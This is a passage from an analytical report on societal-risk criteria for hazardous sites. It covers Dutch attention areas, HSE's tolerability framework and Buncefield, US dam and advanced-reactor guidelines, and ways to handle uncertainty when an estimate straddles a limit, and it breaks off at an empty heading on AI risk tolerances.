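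The ministry rejected the group's proposal to cut off every area at the 10⁻⁸ individual-risk contour. The companies, provinces and municipalities wanted to limit the areas to risks that mattered, while the ministry thought a council should know how far an accident could reach even if it was unlikely. The ministry also sided with RIVM on ventilation. Industry wanted the calculation to assume the air flow in an ordinary home, but schools and hospitals need more ventilation, which lets in more gas and makes the area larger. Like the prescribed F–N calculation, the result combines realistic and cautious assumptions, and a resident cannot tell from the map which of them determined the boundary.

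Councils may still build inside an attention area. The ministry calls it a zone for weighing interests, not a prohibited zone, whereas the 10⁻⁶ limit for individual risk remains binding. New hospitals, care homes and primary schools inside fire or explosion areas must meet extra building requirements. Municipalities decide whether to impose these requirements on other new buildings, and existing buildings are exempt. Municipalities around Utrecht worried that this freedom would lead to unequal protection. Gemeente Rhenen's *Gezamenlijke beleidsnotitie externe veiligheid ODRU*, published in November 2024, offers a common policy so that the regional services need not apply fifteen different ones.

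The F–N curve is now optional, and the old line is at most a yardstick that an authority may choose to use. According to NIPV, an authority deciding on a permit can meet its remaining duty to consider the chance of ten or more deaths by looking at the attention areas, by asking the applicant to calculate the societal risk, or by calculating it itself. Inside a "risk area", where a municipality clusters hazardous activities, the authority does not have to consider societal risk.

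The state now uses the new maps too. Mott MacDonald's *Report External Safety* (2026), written for the ministry of climate policy, compares nine options for the site of two large nuclear reactors. It examines the danger that nearby industry poses to the reactors and their staff, and does not assess the societal risk from the reactors themselves. The consultants assumed that accidents at neighbouring plants are very unlikely and ranked the options by potential impact. An option generally counts as "very high" risk if attention areas and individual-risk contours cover more than half of the main site. Four of the nine options received this rating. The consultants thought that moving the reactors out of the explosion area would be an easy way to reduce the risk at one of the other options, near Terneuzen.

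This is a reasonable way to screen sites before anyone has designed a plant, but it leaves out much of what an F–N curve would show. Mott MacDonald notes that the public map gives no values inside an attention area, so a building just within the edge looks the same as one beside the tank. The attention areas also don't reflect how many people are exposed. They would be the same during peak construction, when up to 8,000 people may work on the site, as when the plant is running with about 1,000.

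## The British criterion and its disputes

Britain has never written a societal-risk line into law, as a limit or an orientation value. HSE's criterion is a single point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year. Inspectors, operators and consultants have had to work out for themselves how to use it when the risk estimate is uncertain.

### From Sizewell to Canvey Island

The framework around the point came from nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, which it did in 1988. The revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), defines tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of some benefit, while expecting somebody to keep it under review and reduce it where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands.

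In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 document, HSE extended the framework to workplace hazards in general and divided risks into three regions.

| Region | HSE's response | Yearly risk of death for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Rules the activity out, barring exceptional reasons, unless the operator can reduce the risk | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public |
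| Tolerable | Allows the activity if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Between the other two regions |
| Broadly acceptable | Usually asks for nothing more, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable measure | Below 1 in a million |

The ALARP test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. An operator may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In its withdrawn guide for inspectors, HSE valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices and multiplied this by a factor of at least 1 that rises with the risk, perhaps up to 10. An operator should therefore be willing to pay between £16,500 and £165,000 a year for a precaution that prevents one expected death per century. Because this sum depends on expected deaths, it should be calculated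 from mean frequencies.

HSE based its limit for accidents that kill many people at once on a political precedent. Parliament had discussed reports on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. A government advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances. HSE warned that the criterion may not suit very different risks, such as burst dams or crushing in stadium crowds.

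Any error in the original risk estimate carries over into a limit based on that precedent. If the Canvey analysts overstated the risk fivefold, ministers tolerated only a fifth of the published figure, and a site that passes today on an accurate estimate could be five times as dangerous as Canvey was. The precedent also covered several installations, whereas HSE applies the limit to one company's site at a time. If ministers were considering the combined risk, allowing each company the full amount is more lenient than what they tolerated.

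### The point and the lines drawn through it

Much of what British practitioners call HSE's societal-risk criteria comes from the inspectors' guide. The 2001 document contains less.

| | 2001 document | Inspectors' guide, now withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths, 1 in 5,000 per year | Proposed limit of tolerability | Same point, but the region above it is "uncomfortably high" |
| Other numbers of deaths | A reference to a publication on ways of extrapolating | A line with an assumed slope of −1 |
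| Lower boundary for societal risk | None | Assumed to be 100 times lower |

The assumed slope makes a large difference away from the point. At 500 deaths, a slope of −1 allows a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, while the Dutch slope of −2 would allow only 2 × 10⁻⁶. At 10 deaths, the steeper line would allow a frequency five times as high as the shallower one.

The change of wording probably reflects a policy that Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) described in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. HSE did not force operators to reduce a purely societal risk, but expected them to adopt cheap measures voluntarily and to make larger improvements when they replaced old plant. Stanley and colleagues, who work as risk consultants, nevertheless found that industry treated "uncomfortably high" and "intolerable" as the same thing. Companies with their own criteria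 usually had to show that these were at least as strict as HSE's, so a figure that HSE had offered as a guideline became a minimum standard in practice.

### Caution and precaution

In the 2001 document, HSE distinguished uncertainty, where analysts know which factors matter but cannot say precisely how likely or severe an accident is, from ignorance, where they have overlooked a factor altogether. HSE offered no calculation to address ignorance, only consultation with a wide range of people and openness to their criticism.

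Analysts treat uncertainty differently depending on how severe it is. Where data are sparse, they can calculate confidence limits and test how far each assumption changes the result. Where several models could describe the same process, HSE relies on peer review, and on expert judgement if nobody can test the models. As doubt about the frequency grows, analysts make more cautious assumptions, which are also harder to check. At the extreme, they assume that the accident will happen and consider only its consequences. If the consequences are unknown, they assume some, for instance by treating a suspected carcinogen as a confirmed one.

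HSE invokes the precautionary principle only if two conditions hold. There must be good reason, from evidence or a plausible theory, to believe that serious harm might occur, however unlikely. The uncertainty must also be so great that nobody can judge the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue the assessment. Almost every large chemical plant meets the first condition. The site in the worked example, with its error factor of 10, would hardly meet the second, because analysts routinely calculate with figures that uncertain.

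Analysts who assume that an accident will happen have no frequency to plot, so they cannot use the 50-death point. Precaution in HSE's sense therefore replaces the criterion rather than adding a safety margin to the curve. HSE named no error factor or percentile at which analysts should switch to precaution. It did record the argument that going too far, by assuming worst cases with little resemblance to reality, alarms the public and leads to disproportionate costs.

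Short of that extreme, how cautious an estimate should be depends on its purpose, as O'Donnell (2009) explained on behalf of HSE in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*. An operator deciding which safeguard to improve should use the site's own data and may aim for a best estimate. For planning advice, HSE generally uses data typical of the industry and a "cautious best estimate", because the resulting controls will stay in place for some time. The same plant can therefore have a different curve for each purpose.

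HSE also had a more basic reason for not relying on the number alone, which was that the analyst's choices, such as the period over which accidents are counted, can change the result. A long period provides more data but includes some accidents on plant that no longer resembles the site, while a short period may miss the accidents that matter. HSE therefore wanted decision-makers to combine the estimate with what engineers had learned about the plant's weaknesses.

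### Acceptable "subject to uncertainty"

A full QRA takes time and expertise, and operators were reluctant to pay for one. HSE therefore gave its inspectors quick methods that reduce societal risk to one number, a risk integral:

risk integral = Σ fᵢ × Nᵢᵃ

where fᵢ and Nᵢ are the frequency and deaths of accident i. This is an expected disutility of the kind Evans and Verlander favoured, in which an exponent a above 1 gives large accidents extra weight. If a is 1, the integral is simply the expected number of deaths per year, which HSE calls the potential loss of life. HSE came to prefer this version after research questioned the extra weight.

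The roughest method, ARICOMAH, starts from the worst accident alone. The inspector estimates its frequency and its death toll, N_max, and the method assumes that the rest of the F–N curve rises to the left with a slope of −1. The expected number of deaths is then

f × N_max × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N_max)

The worst accident at the worked site kills 100 people and has a mean frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per year. The formula gives about 4 × 10⁻⁵ expected deaths per year, while adding up both scenarios gives 9 × 10⁻⁵. An error of a factor of two is reasonable for a method that uses only the worst accident.

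HSE's boundaries for the potential loss of life were 75,000 and 520. The unit is evidently deaths per million years, because a curve that follows the line 10⁻²/N up to 1,000 deaths gives 0.075 expected deaths per year. The lower figure matches a curve that follows a line 100 times lower, up to 100 deaths. The boundaries are about 144 times apart, although HSE described the gap as two orders of magnitude.

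The integral and the original point can give different verdicts. For example, a site might have only one possible accident, which would kill 50 people and is expected once in 1,000 years. That frequency is five times the limit set by the point, but the site's potential loss of life is 50,000 per million years, well below the upper boundary. The verdicts differ because the integral spreads the allowance over accidents of every size, and this site's single accident takes up most of it.

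Inspectors could accept established good practice as sufficient if the societal risk was broadly acceptable "subject to uncertainty" and no person or group faced a relatively high individual risk that was not ALARP. HSE did not define how much uncertainty was too much. This matters for the worked site, whose potential loss of life is 88 per million years on the mean frequencies and 330 with both frequencies at their 95th percentiles. Both values are below 520. But the lower line on the F–N plot allows 10⁻⁵ per year at 10 deaths, the same as the Dutch limit there, and the site has about a one-in-five chance of exceeding that frequency.

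An inspector in this position did not have to pass or fail the site. HSE told inspectors to treat the values as an indication of the level of risk, and to expect a deeper analysis the closer a site came to the upper boundary. The operator then had to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it had not done it. The whole assessment team decided whether the answers were good enough. When the number was in doubt, the operator therefore had to do a more thorough study and perhaps add some safeguards, much as in the graded schemes that other regulators use.

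This approach suits an uncertain estimate better than a sharp limit does, but the result depends heavily on the team applying it. Two teams could interpret the same error band differently without breaking any rule.

### Site-wide limits applied to single accidents

HSE's criterion covers all the accidents on a site together, but companies often study one accident at a time using layer of protection analysis (LOPA). This method estimates how often an accident would get past each of the plant's safeguards, and so how reliable any additional safety system needs to be. Stanley and colleagues reported that companies frequently set the wrong targets for these studies. Nicholls and Smith (2020), in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, called it "meaningless" to apply HSE's criteria to a single event without adjusting them.

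As with the reactor chart that Jamali criticised, accidents that each meet the limit can exceed it when their frequencies are added. Ten accidents that would each kill 10 people, at 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year each, are individually at half the extended British line but together at five times it. Judging them separately can shift a verdict as much as an error factor of 10 can, and an uncertainty analysis will not reveal the mistake, because all ten estimates may be accurate.

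Stanley and colleagues proposed separate targets for single accidents. For an existing site, they started from the middle of the tolerable region, which is a tenth of the upper line, and divided by ten to leave room for other accidents. For a new site, they started from the broadly acceptable line and also divided by ten.

| Deaths | Upper line for the whole site, per year | Target for one accident, existing site | Target for one accident, new site |
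|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

Dividing by ten assumes that a site has about ten possible accidents of similar size, so it is too lenient for a refinery with fifty and too strict for a depot with two. Stanley and colleagues presented it only as a rule of thumb. An F–N curve for the whole site does not need this assumption.

Some companies make the opposite mistake. They take a limit of 10⁻⁵ per year for one person's risk and conclude that an accident affecting ten people may happen only once in a million years. The limit on each person's risk does not depend on how many others are nearby, so this mistake can lead to an expensive safety system that the plant does not need. Stanley and colleagues also found studies in which several mistakes had cancelled out, so correcting them changed the result little.

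### Fifty sites and a consultation

HSE used information from operators' safety reports to estimate societal risk around every major-hazard site in the country. According to O'Donnell, about 50 of roughly 1,400 installations exceeded the criterion.

The estimates probably overstate the risk. HSE has to assume that a site holds the maximum quantity of each substance for which it has consent, since the operator could bring in that much at any time, but many operators hold far less. HSE did not publish how far above the point the 50 sites were, so nobody outside HSE can tell how many would still be above it on best estimates, or how many other sites were just below it.

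In April 2007 HSE asked the public whether operators and planners should take societal risk into account. HSE summarised the 94 responses in *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 97 per cent wanted societal risk considered in the control of hazardous sites and 96 per cent wanted planning authorities to consider it.

The objections came mainly from industry and concerned the details. Some respondents thought the calculations too imprecise for decisions about a particular site, since they depend on many assumptions about how often equipment fails. Others asked whether HSE should use actual stocks instead of consented quantities, and whether it should count workers on the site. Operators thought it unfair to have to pay for extra safeguards because a council had let people build houses next door. Most respondents agreed that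 whoever increases the risk should pay.

About one in six respondents wanted HSE to consider a site's safety record, but a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of very rare disasters. A site whose risk is ten times HSE's limit still has a 92 per cent chance of operating for 40 years without an accident that kills 50 or more people.

HSE took the technical questions, including whether to give large accidents extra weight, to an advisory group of specialists from universities, industry and government. O'Donnell reported that a review of the literature found little evidence that people object to many deaths in one accident as such. People react more strongly to accidents that they dread, that seem to warn of further danger, or for which they can blame a company or the government. A second study found some support for considering aversion to large accidents in the final decision, but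 concluded that on balance analysts should leave it out of the risk estimate.

Giving extra weight to accidents with many deaths also creates a loophole, because a developer can lower the total score by splitting an estate into separate applications. Suppose one accident would kill all 100 residents of a proposed estate. With an exponent of 1.4, which roughly reproduces the boundaries HSE published for its weighted integral, the estate adds 631 times the accident's frequency to the score. If the developer instead submits ten applications for 10 residents each, and the council scores each separately, the ten together add only 251 times the frequency. With an exponent of 1, the total is 100 times the frequency whether or not the estate is split.

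O'Donnell saw no significant disadvantage in F–N curves beyond a "concern over validity", a phrase that understates Evans and Verlander's objections. HSE did not intend to rely on the curve alone and was testing a package of methods on seven sites in three council areas. In one sample scheme, three lines divided the F–N plot into four bands, and HSE would advise firmly against new buildings if the curve was well above the top line. Another option was to map expected deaths per hectare and treat further building as inadvisable wherever they exceeded 0.01 per year. A single hectare at that threshold has as many expected deaths per year as a 50-death accident causes at HSE's limiting frequency. HSE planned to introduce the new system in 2010/11 if other government departments agreed.

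### Buncefield

By then an accident had made the question more urgent. On 11 December 2005, explosions and fires destroyed much of the Buncefield oil depot near Hemel Hempstead. They injured more than 40 people and damaged homes and businesses, but killed nobody. When the depot opened some 40 years earlier, there were few houses and no commercial buildings nearby, but councils had since approved one development after another.

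The investigators objected to this piecemeal growth. In the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008), they criticised a planning system that could not take account of the total number of people at risk. They also complained that HSE's assessments for planning did not match those for controlling the site itself. They wanted the government to begin a wide-ranging review at once and to make several changes:

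- Planning decisions should take account of societal risk, using a QRA for each site in place of the generic method for fuel depots.
- The calculations should use the risk of death instead of the risk of a "dangerous dose".
- HSE should develop guidance on tolerability limits, for national agreement.
- Site operators should contribute much more of the technical analysis, with HSE overseeing its quality.
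- Local planning authorities should keep the final decision.

The board knew that the estimates were poor but asked the government to use societal risk "whatever the current deficiencies in its estimation and application". This request is defensible because a system that ignores the existing population in effect treats its size as irrelevant, which is less accurate than almost any calculation. But a QRA written before 2005 might not have helped much at Buncefield. The industry and its regulators had not considered such a vapour cloud explosion credible at a fuel depot, so analysts would have left it off the list of accidents. In HSE's terms this was ignorance, and the remedy was to look for accidents missing from the list.

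Ministers had already agreed, after the 2007 consultation, that HSE should include societal risk in its planning advice. The UK Government's *The Buncefield Investigation* (November 2008) replied to the board's reports on fuel depot design and emergency planning, but left the report on land-use planning to a later response from the Communities Secretary. Ten years later, Stanley and colleagues wrote that there was still no agreement to use local societal risk in planning, although in their experience it played a part in some cases, such as schools and hospitals. They also mentioned the chemical industry's concern that strict criteria would put British companies at a disadvantage abroad.

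### Planning advice today

HSE still bases its planning advice on individual risk. For most sites it draws three zones, based on the yearly chance that a typical resident would receive a dangerous dose. That dose would severely distress everyone exposed, send some to hospital and kill about 1 per cent. Councils and developers enter a proposal into a web app, which combines the zone with the type of building.

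| Proposed development | Inner zone (above 10 in a million) | Middle zone (1 to 10 in a million) | Outer zone (0.3 to 1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Houses | Advises against | No objection | No objection |
| Primary school or old people's home | Advises against | Advises against | No objection |
| Large hospital or football ground | Advises against | Advises against | Advises against |

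The method partly accounts for the number of people at risk, because larger developments can move into a more sensitive category. It does not count people who already live nearby, so HSE would give the same advice on a new street in the middle zone whether the site had 200 neighbours or 20,000. The web app also cannot detect a long series of small developments. Under government guidance, councils should watch for these and for large schemes that developers have split into smaller applications.

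Like the Dutch fixed calculation, HSE's advice gives the council no error band. HSE uses the consented quantities and assumptions it describes as "cautious, but not pessimistic", and a house just inside a contour gets different advice from one just outside. According to HSE's *About land use planning*, an independent reviewer found that in most circumstances its methods were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic compared with those of others. This is some reassurance about the typical result, but it does not show how far the contour around a particular site might be wrong.

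Large petrol depots now have an additional zone extending 150 metres from the walls that would contain a spill. The web app cannot handle proposals inside this zone, so councils must refer them to HSE. The council makes the final decision both inside and outside the zone, and may approve a building against HSE's advice after careful consideration. In England and Wales, HSE can then ask ministers to take over the decision, but it normally does so only in cases of exceptional concern.

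## Graded responses when the uncertainty band straddles the line

British inspectors could respond to a doubtful estimate by asking more questions instead of giving a verdict. Two American schemes, one for government dams and one for new types of nuclear reactor, set out such graded responses in more detail. When part of the uncertainty band lies above the line, the authority can order a study, demand extra margin, temporarily restrict operations or start reducing the risk.

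### Dams above and below the guideline

The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, owns 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could have serious consequences. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) explain how it judges them. For each way a dam might fail, such as water eroding a channel through the foundation, a team of engineers splits the process into a chain of events and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Few of these probabilities come directly from statistics. Except for floods and earthquakes, the team usually starts from a probability of one half, or from the record of past incidents, and adjusts it for what they know about the dam. The team then adds up the failure modes to get a yearly probability of failure and an expected number of deaths per year.

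The Bureau compares these totals with a guideline in three parts:

| Deaths if the dam fails | Guideline value |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per year |
| 10 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ expected deaths per year, which is the line 10⁻³/N |
| More than 1,000 | Failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per year |

At 100 deaths, the guideline is a tenth of the extended British limit and a hundred times the Dutch one. Unlike those lines, it levels off at 10⁻⁶ per year. The Bureau of Reclamation now justifies this by diminishing returns, but epistemic uncertainty is another reason for it. *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a Bureau chapter covering its own practice and the Army Corps of Engineers', describes predictions of events rarer than about one in a million per year as extremely uncertain. The flat part is lenient towards the largest disasters. A dam that could kill 10,000 people, with a failure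 probability just under 10⁻⁶ per year, falls below the guideline even though its expected deaths are almost ten times what the sloping part allows. The Bureau expects its engineers to look harder for practicable improvements at such dams.

Above the guideline there is "increasing justification" to reduce the risk or understand it better, and below it the justification decreases. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines Rationale* says one reason for this wording is that risk is only one input to the decision, but adds that engineers should make every effort to meet the guidelines.

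The Bureau plots a point for each failure mode and one for the whole dam, while the Corps also draws an F–N curve. The 2019 chapter compares the two charts for an example dam with three failure modes. The dam's failure probability is 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, about four times the guideline, and its expected deaths are 0.02 per year, twenty times the guideline. The F–N curve is also above the 10⁻³/N line along its whole length, and its intolerability ratio is highest at 34 deaths, where it reaches about 13. The Bureau finds its own chart easier for decision-makers to understand. The Corps values the extra information in the curve, which shows that some failures of this dam would kill 15 people and others 225.

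### Uncertainty and confidence

Two uncertainty bands run through the point for the whole dam, one for the failure probability and one for expected deaths. A template once calculated them by adding the lower and upper bounds of all the failure modes. The Bureau of Reclamation abandoned this method because percentiles generally cannot be added, and teams now choose the bands themselves. The Bureau had also noticed that engineers treated the calculated bands as objective and hesitated to change them, even when the bands misrepresented what the team knew.

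The Bureau distinguishes the width of a band from confidence in the result. Confidence is high if new information is unlikely to change the best estimate enough to affect the decision. At the worked site, the error factor is 10 whichever line an official uses. Confidence is high against the extended British line because the whole band lies far below it. The mean curve has a ratio of 0.81 against the Dutch line, so a modest revision would push it over and confidence is low.

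The Bureau of Reclamation combines risk and confidence as follows:

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above the guideline | Second priority: collect data and estimate the risk again | First priority: plan to reduce the risk and identify interim measures |
| Below the guideline | Third priority: study further, or do nothing if that is justified | Fourth priority: do nothing, or take cheap and prudent measures |

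Under this scheme, with the Dutch line as the limit, the site in the worked example would belong to the third group, so it would neither fail nor pass outright.

Teams sometimes also estimate the likelihood of exceeding the guidelines, which is similar to the crossing probability. An earlier edition, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* of 2011, suggested looking at how far the band extends above the guideline. It also warned that a mean far from the median may mean a few high values are driving the estimate.

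### Urgency and interim measures

After a team decides whether a dam needs action, it gives the dam one of five priority ratings. The Bureau of Reclamation lists typical characteristics for each rating but sets no numerical thresholds.

| Rating | Typical risk | Typical confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, immediate | Extremely high, with direct evidence of a condition that could lead to failure | High |
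| 2, urgent | Very high | High |
| 3, high | Relatively high | Moderate to high |
| 4, moderate | Near the guideline, or relatively high but poorly known | Varies |
| 5, low | Relatively low | High |

A weakness that could cause a failure during normal operation is more urgent than one that needs a rare flood or earthquake.

Low confidence can lower a dam's rating. In 2011 the urgent category explicitly included dams that engineers only suspected of posing a very high risk. The 2022 description of that category mentions only high confidence, although the joint federal categories in the 2019 chapter still give such dams high urgency. The older rule seems better, because two dams with the same mean failure probability and the same death toll are equally dangerous next year, however well engineers understand them. Rebuilding the well-understood dam first makes sense because the money is less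 likely to be wasted, but the other dam needs an urgent study.

The Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) has five similar classes. Its dam safety regulation, *ER 1110-2-1156* (2014), did not allow a dam into the safest class until the Corps had fully evaluated it. A poorly understood dam therefore could not get the best rating, though it sometimes can under a percentile test. The Corps also requires a plan for interim measures at every dam in the three most urgent classes.

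Interim measures include closer monitoring, stockpiling repair materials and lowering the reservoir. They are meant to reduce the risk during the wait, so the Bureau does not require them to bring it below the guideline. For permanent repairs, its rule of thumb is a mean risk no more than one-tenth of the guideline, so that it is less likely to have to reopen the case after later studies. It may accept a smaller margin if reducing the risk by that last factor of ten would more than double the cost.

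### Reactor events near a category boundary

Designers of reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water have little operating experience to draw on. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, wrote guidance for them, *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), known as NEI 18-04. Designers who follow it group similar accident sequences into families, plot each family's mean frequency against its mean radiation dose at the edge of the site, and compare these points with a frequency–consequence target.

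| Category | Mean frequency per plant-year | Target dose |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 10⁻² or more | 1 rem between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻², less for more frequent events |
| Design basis event | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | Rises from 1 to 25 rem as frequency falls |
| Beyond design basis event | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | Rises from 25 to 750 rem as frequency falls |

An event's mean frequency determines its category, but designers also calculate the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the band between them straddles a boundary, they evaluate the event in both categories. For example, if a leak has a mean frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and an error factor of 10, the 95th percentile is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the designer must also treat the leak as a design basis event. A dose of 40 rem would meet the target of about 54 rem at the mean frequency but exceed 25 rem, the most the target allows for any design basis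 event.

If the uncertainty band straddles the target, the uncertainty would be considered in the review of defence in depth, meaning the independent layers of protection around the radioactive material. The design would not be unacceptable for this reason, since NEI does not treat the target as a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable results. After the review, the designer may change the plant, strengthen its operating programmes or use more cautious assumptions in the separate safety analysis. Unlike the target, the federal dose limit is firm in that analysis, and the 95th percentile of the dose for each design basis accident must meet it.

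NEI's trigger is easier to check than the Bureau's judgement of confidence, but as with other percentile tests, greater uncertainty can lower the percentile. If the mean stays at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the error factor rises from 10 to 40, the 95th percentile falls just below 10⁻⁴ and the second evaluation is no longer required. The April 2019 edition is also inconsistent about frequent events. One passage requires a second evaluation if the 5th percentile is below 10⁻², and another only if it is below 10⁻⁴. An event with a mean of 2 × 10⁻² and an error factor of 10 meets the first condition but not the second.

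Designers must pay attention even to events well below the target. An event counts as risk-significant if its dose exceeds 2.5 millirem and its frequency is at least 1 per cent of the target frequency for that dose. Separate limits apply to the combined risk of all events. One limits the risk of early death to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year for the average person within a mile of the site boundary. These limits reduce the danger that Jamali saw in judging accident sequences one at a time.

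### When a study can change the verdict

Under both schemes, the analyst may have to gather more evidence, but a study is worth its cost only if some plausible result would change the action taken. The Bureau of Reclamation advised engineers to ask what range of results a study might produce, how the risk would change over that range and whether the dam's priority rating could change.

Suppose the frequencies of both accidents at the example site depend on the same unknown leak rate, and a survey of valves would cut the error factor from 10 to 3. The survey would also move the median, but nobody knows beforehand in which direction. The table gives some possible results for the frequency of the ten-death accident, for which the Dutch limit is 10⁻⁵ per year. The frequency of the 100-death accident would change in proportion.

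| New median | New mean | Mean test | New 95th percentile | 95th percentile test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | Passes | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Passes |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ (unchanged) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Passes | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Passes |
| 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Passes | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | Fails |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Fails | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Fails |

The site now passes the mean test and fails the 95th percentile test. On the analyst's distribution, the survey has about a 21 per cent chance of reversing the mean test verdict and a 53 per cent chance of reversing the percentile test verdict. Narrowing the band without moving the median can reverse only the percentile test verdict. At a site with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁶, narrowing the band could also reverse the mean test verdict, because that site fails the mean test with an error factor of 10 and passes with a factor below about 7. Against the extended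 British line, no plausible survey result would change either verdict, so a survey done only to check compliance would be wasted.

A survey may raise or lower the mean. At the worked site, the mean has a 73 per cent chance of falling, but the possible rises are larger than the possible falls. The probability-weighted average of the means the survey might produce equals the present mean. An operator therefore cannot expect a survey to lower the mean on average, and an official who assumes it will is in effect already using a lower estimate.

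The value of the survey also depends on what the operator could do with the result. Better valves might, for example, cut both frequencies by 90 per cent for 40 years. On present knowledge, the valves would be worth about £52,000, without discounting and at £16.5 million per prevented death, the top of the range HSE once suggested. If they cost £100,000, the operator should not buy them yet. The survey has roughly a one-in-eight chance of showing that they are worth buying. Allowing for the size of the possible gains, the survey is worth about £15,000. Even perfect knowledge of the leak rate would be worth only about £19,000.

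If the valves cost £10,000, the operator should install them without doing the survey first. The survey would have nearly a one-in-four chance of showing that the valves were unnecessary, but it is worth only about £1,000 because it could save so little. These figures leave out the value of getting the permit decision right, which could justify a more expensive survey if the whole site were at stake.

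### Discretion and delay

A graded response gives those who apply it wide discretion. At the Bureau of Reclamation, a technical team proposes a decision and writes a "dam safety case" to support it. If the case is good, a dam can remain above the guideline without further action, much as a Dutch council could exceed the orientation value if it gave reasons. The Bureau wants the argument to be "definitive, rather than balanced", and the same team chooses an uncertainty band consistent with it, so decision-makers could easily receive a band that suits the recommendation. Independent reviewers are a partial safeguard, but it would be safer for the team to fix the band before deciding what to recommend.

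Further study also takes time. The Bureau of Reclamation's policy on dam safety decisions allows it to monitor or analyse a problem while it continues to operate the dam. In an older version of the policy, archived in 2009, the Bureau promised a documented decision on every issue "in a timely manner" (Bureau of Reclamation). The Corps has separate queues for studying problems, planning repairs and funding them, and a more urgent dam can move ahead of those already waiting. If the example dam with three failure modes waited ten years without interim measures, it would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of failing, and the expected number of deaths over that period would be 0.2.

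The owner has a reason to keep studying the dam, because a study is usually cheaper than a repair and engineers can nearly always find something else they don't know. The Bureau of Reclamation recognised in 2011 that extra work sometimes leaves the uncertainty as large as before. It also expected most studies of dams in the fourth category to wait until after the next comprehensive review.

According to the 2019 chapter, greater uncertainty increases the risk borne by the dam's owner. This is true of the risk to the owner's money and reputation, but the people downstream bear the risk of drowning. Lowering the reservoir during a study protects them but leaves less water for its users. An authority can limit the delay by stating in advance what action each result would lead to, setting a deadline, and imposing an interim restriction if the study is late. A restriction that burdens the owner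 also reduces the incentive to prolong the study.

### Describing the background knowledge

In *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, Roger Flage and Terje Aven of the University of Stavanger regard a probability as the analyst's own degree of uncertainty, based on certain background knowledge. They object to treating it as an unknown quantity with an error band. On their view, there is no true F–N curve for a family of curves to surround. The analyst would report one curve, the mean curve for the worked site, and tell the decision-maker how strong the knowledge behind it is.

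Flage and Aven give the example of an offshore platform where gas might leak and explode. The analyst may have only a crude model of how the gas spreads, and may use the average number of workers nearby although the actual number varies widely. The calculated probability of ignition does not show that the model is crude. Flage and Aven therefore propose rating each such factor in two ways.

| Rating | Uncertainty | Sensitivity |
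|---|---|---|
| Significant | Poorly understood phenomena, strong simplifications, missing or unreliable data, or disagreement among experts | A relatively small change in the input would alter the conclusion |
| Minor | Well-understood phenomena, reasonable assumptions, plenty of reliable data and broad agreement among experts | Only an unrealistically large change would alter the conclusion |

Uncertainty is rated significant if any one of the conditions for that rating is met, but minor only if all the conditions for a minor rating are met. Cases in between are rated moderate. A factor that is both very uncertain and very influential deserves closer analysis.

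The Bureau of Reclamation described a case where this helps. Engineers may disagree about what a piece of evidence means, with one interpretation giving a high range of risk and another a low one. A mean between the two may not represent the risk well, and decision-makers learn more if they see both ranges and the assumption that separates them. In the foreword to USACE's *Principles of Risk Analysis for Water Resources* (2017), the Corps' chief economist, David Moser, wrote that any decision document must include the effect of uncertainties and the overall confidence in the results.

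At the worked site, the assumed error factor would rate as a significant sensitivity against the Dutch line, because raising it from 10 to 13 makes the mean curve fail. It would be a minor sensitivity against the British line. An official who saw only the two mean-curve ratios would know that one margin was much larger, but not which assumption to question.

Flage and Aven also argue that a measure that reduces uncertainty can reduce risk even if the calculated figures hardly change. This conflicts with the argument from next year's probability, at least if the probabilities are sound. Their point is more persuasive when an analyst has little basis for the figures, because a backup system may then protect people if the model is wrong.

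Their method gives no rule for compliance. They think preset acceptance criteria cover only the probabilities, so the decision-maker has to judge from the whole description. Two officials could read the same ratings and reach opposite decisions, which would be hard to defend if an operator appealed. The ratings are easier to use for choosing what to study. At the worked site, the analyst would study the leak rate before the weather model if doubling the leak rate would change the verdict and doubling the spread of wind speeds would not.

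## Numeric risk tolerances for AI

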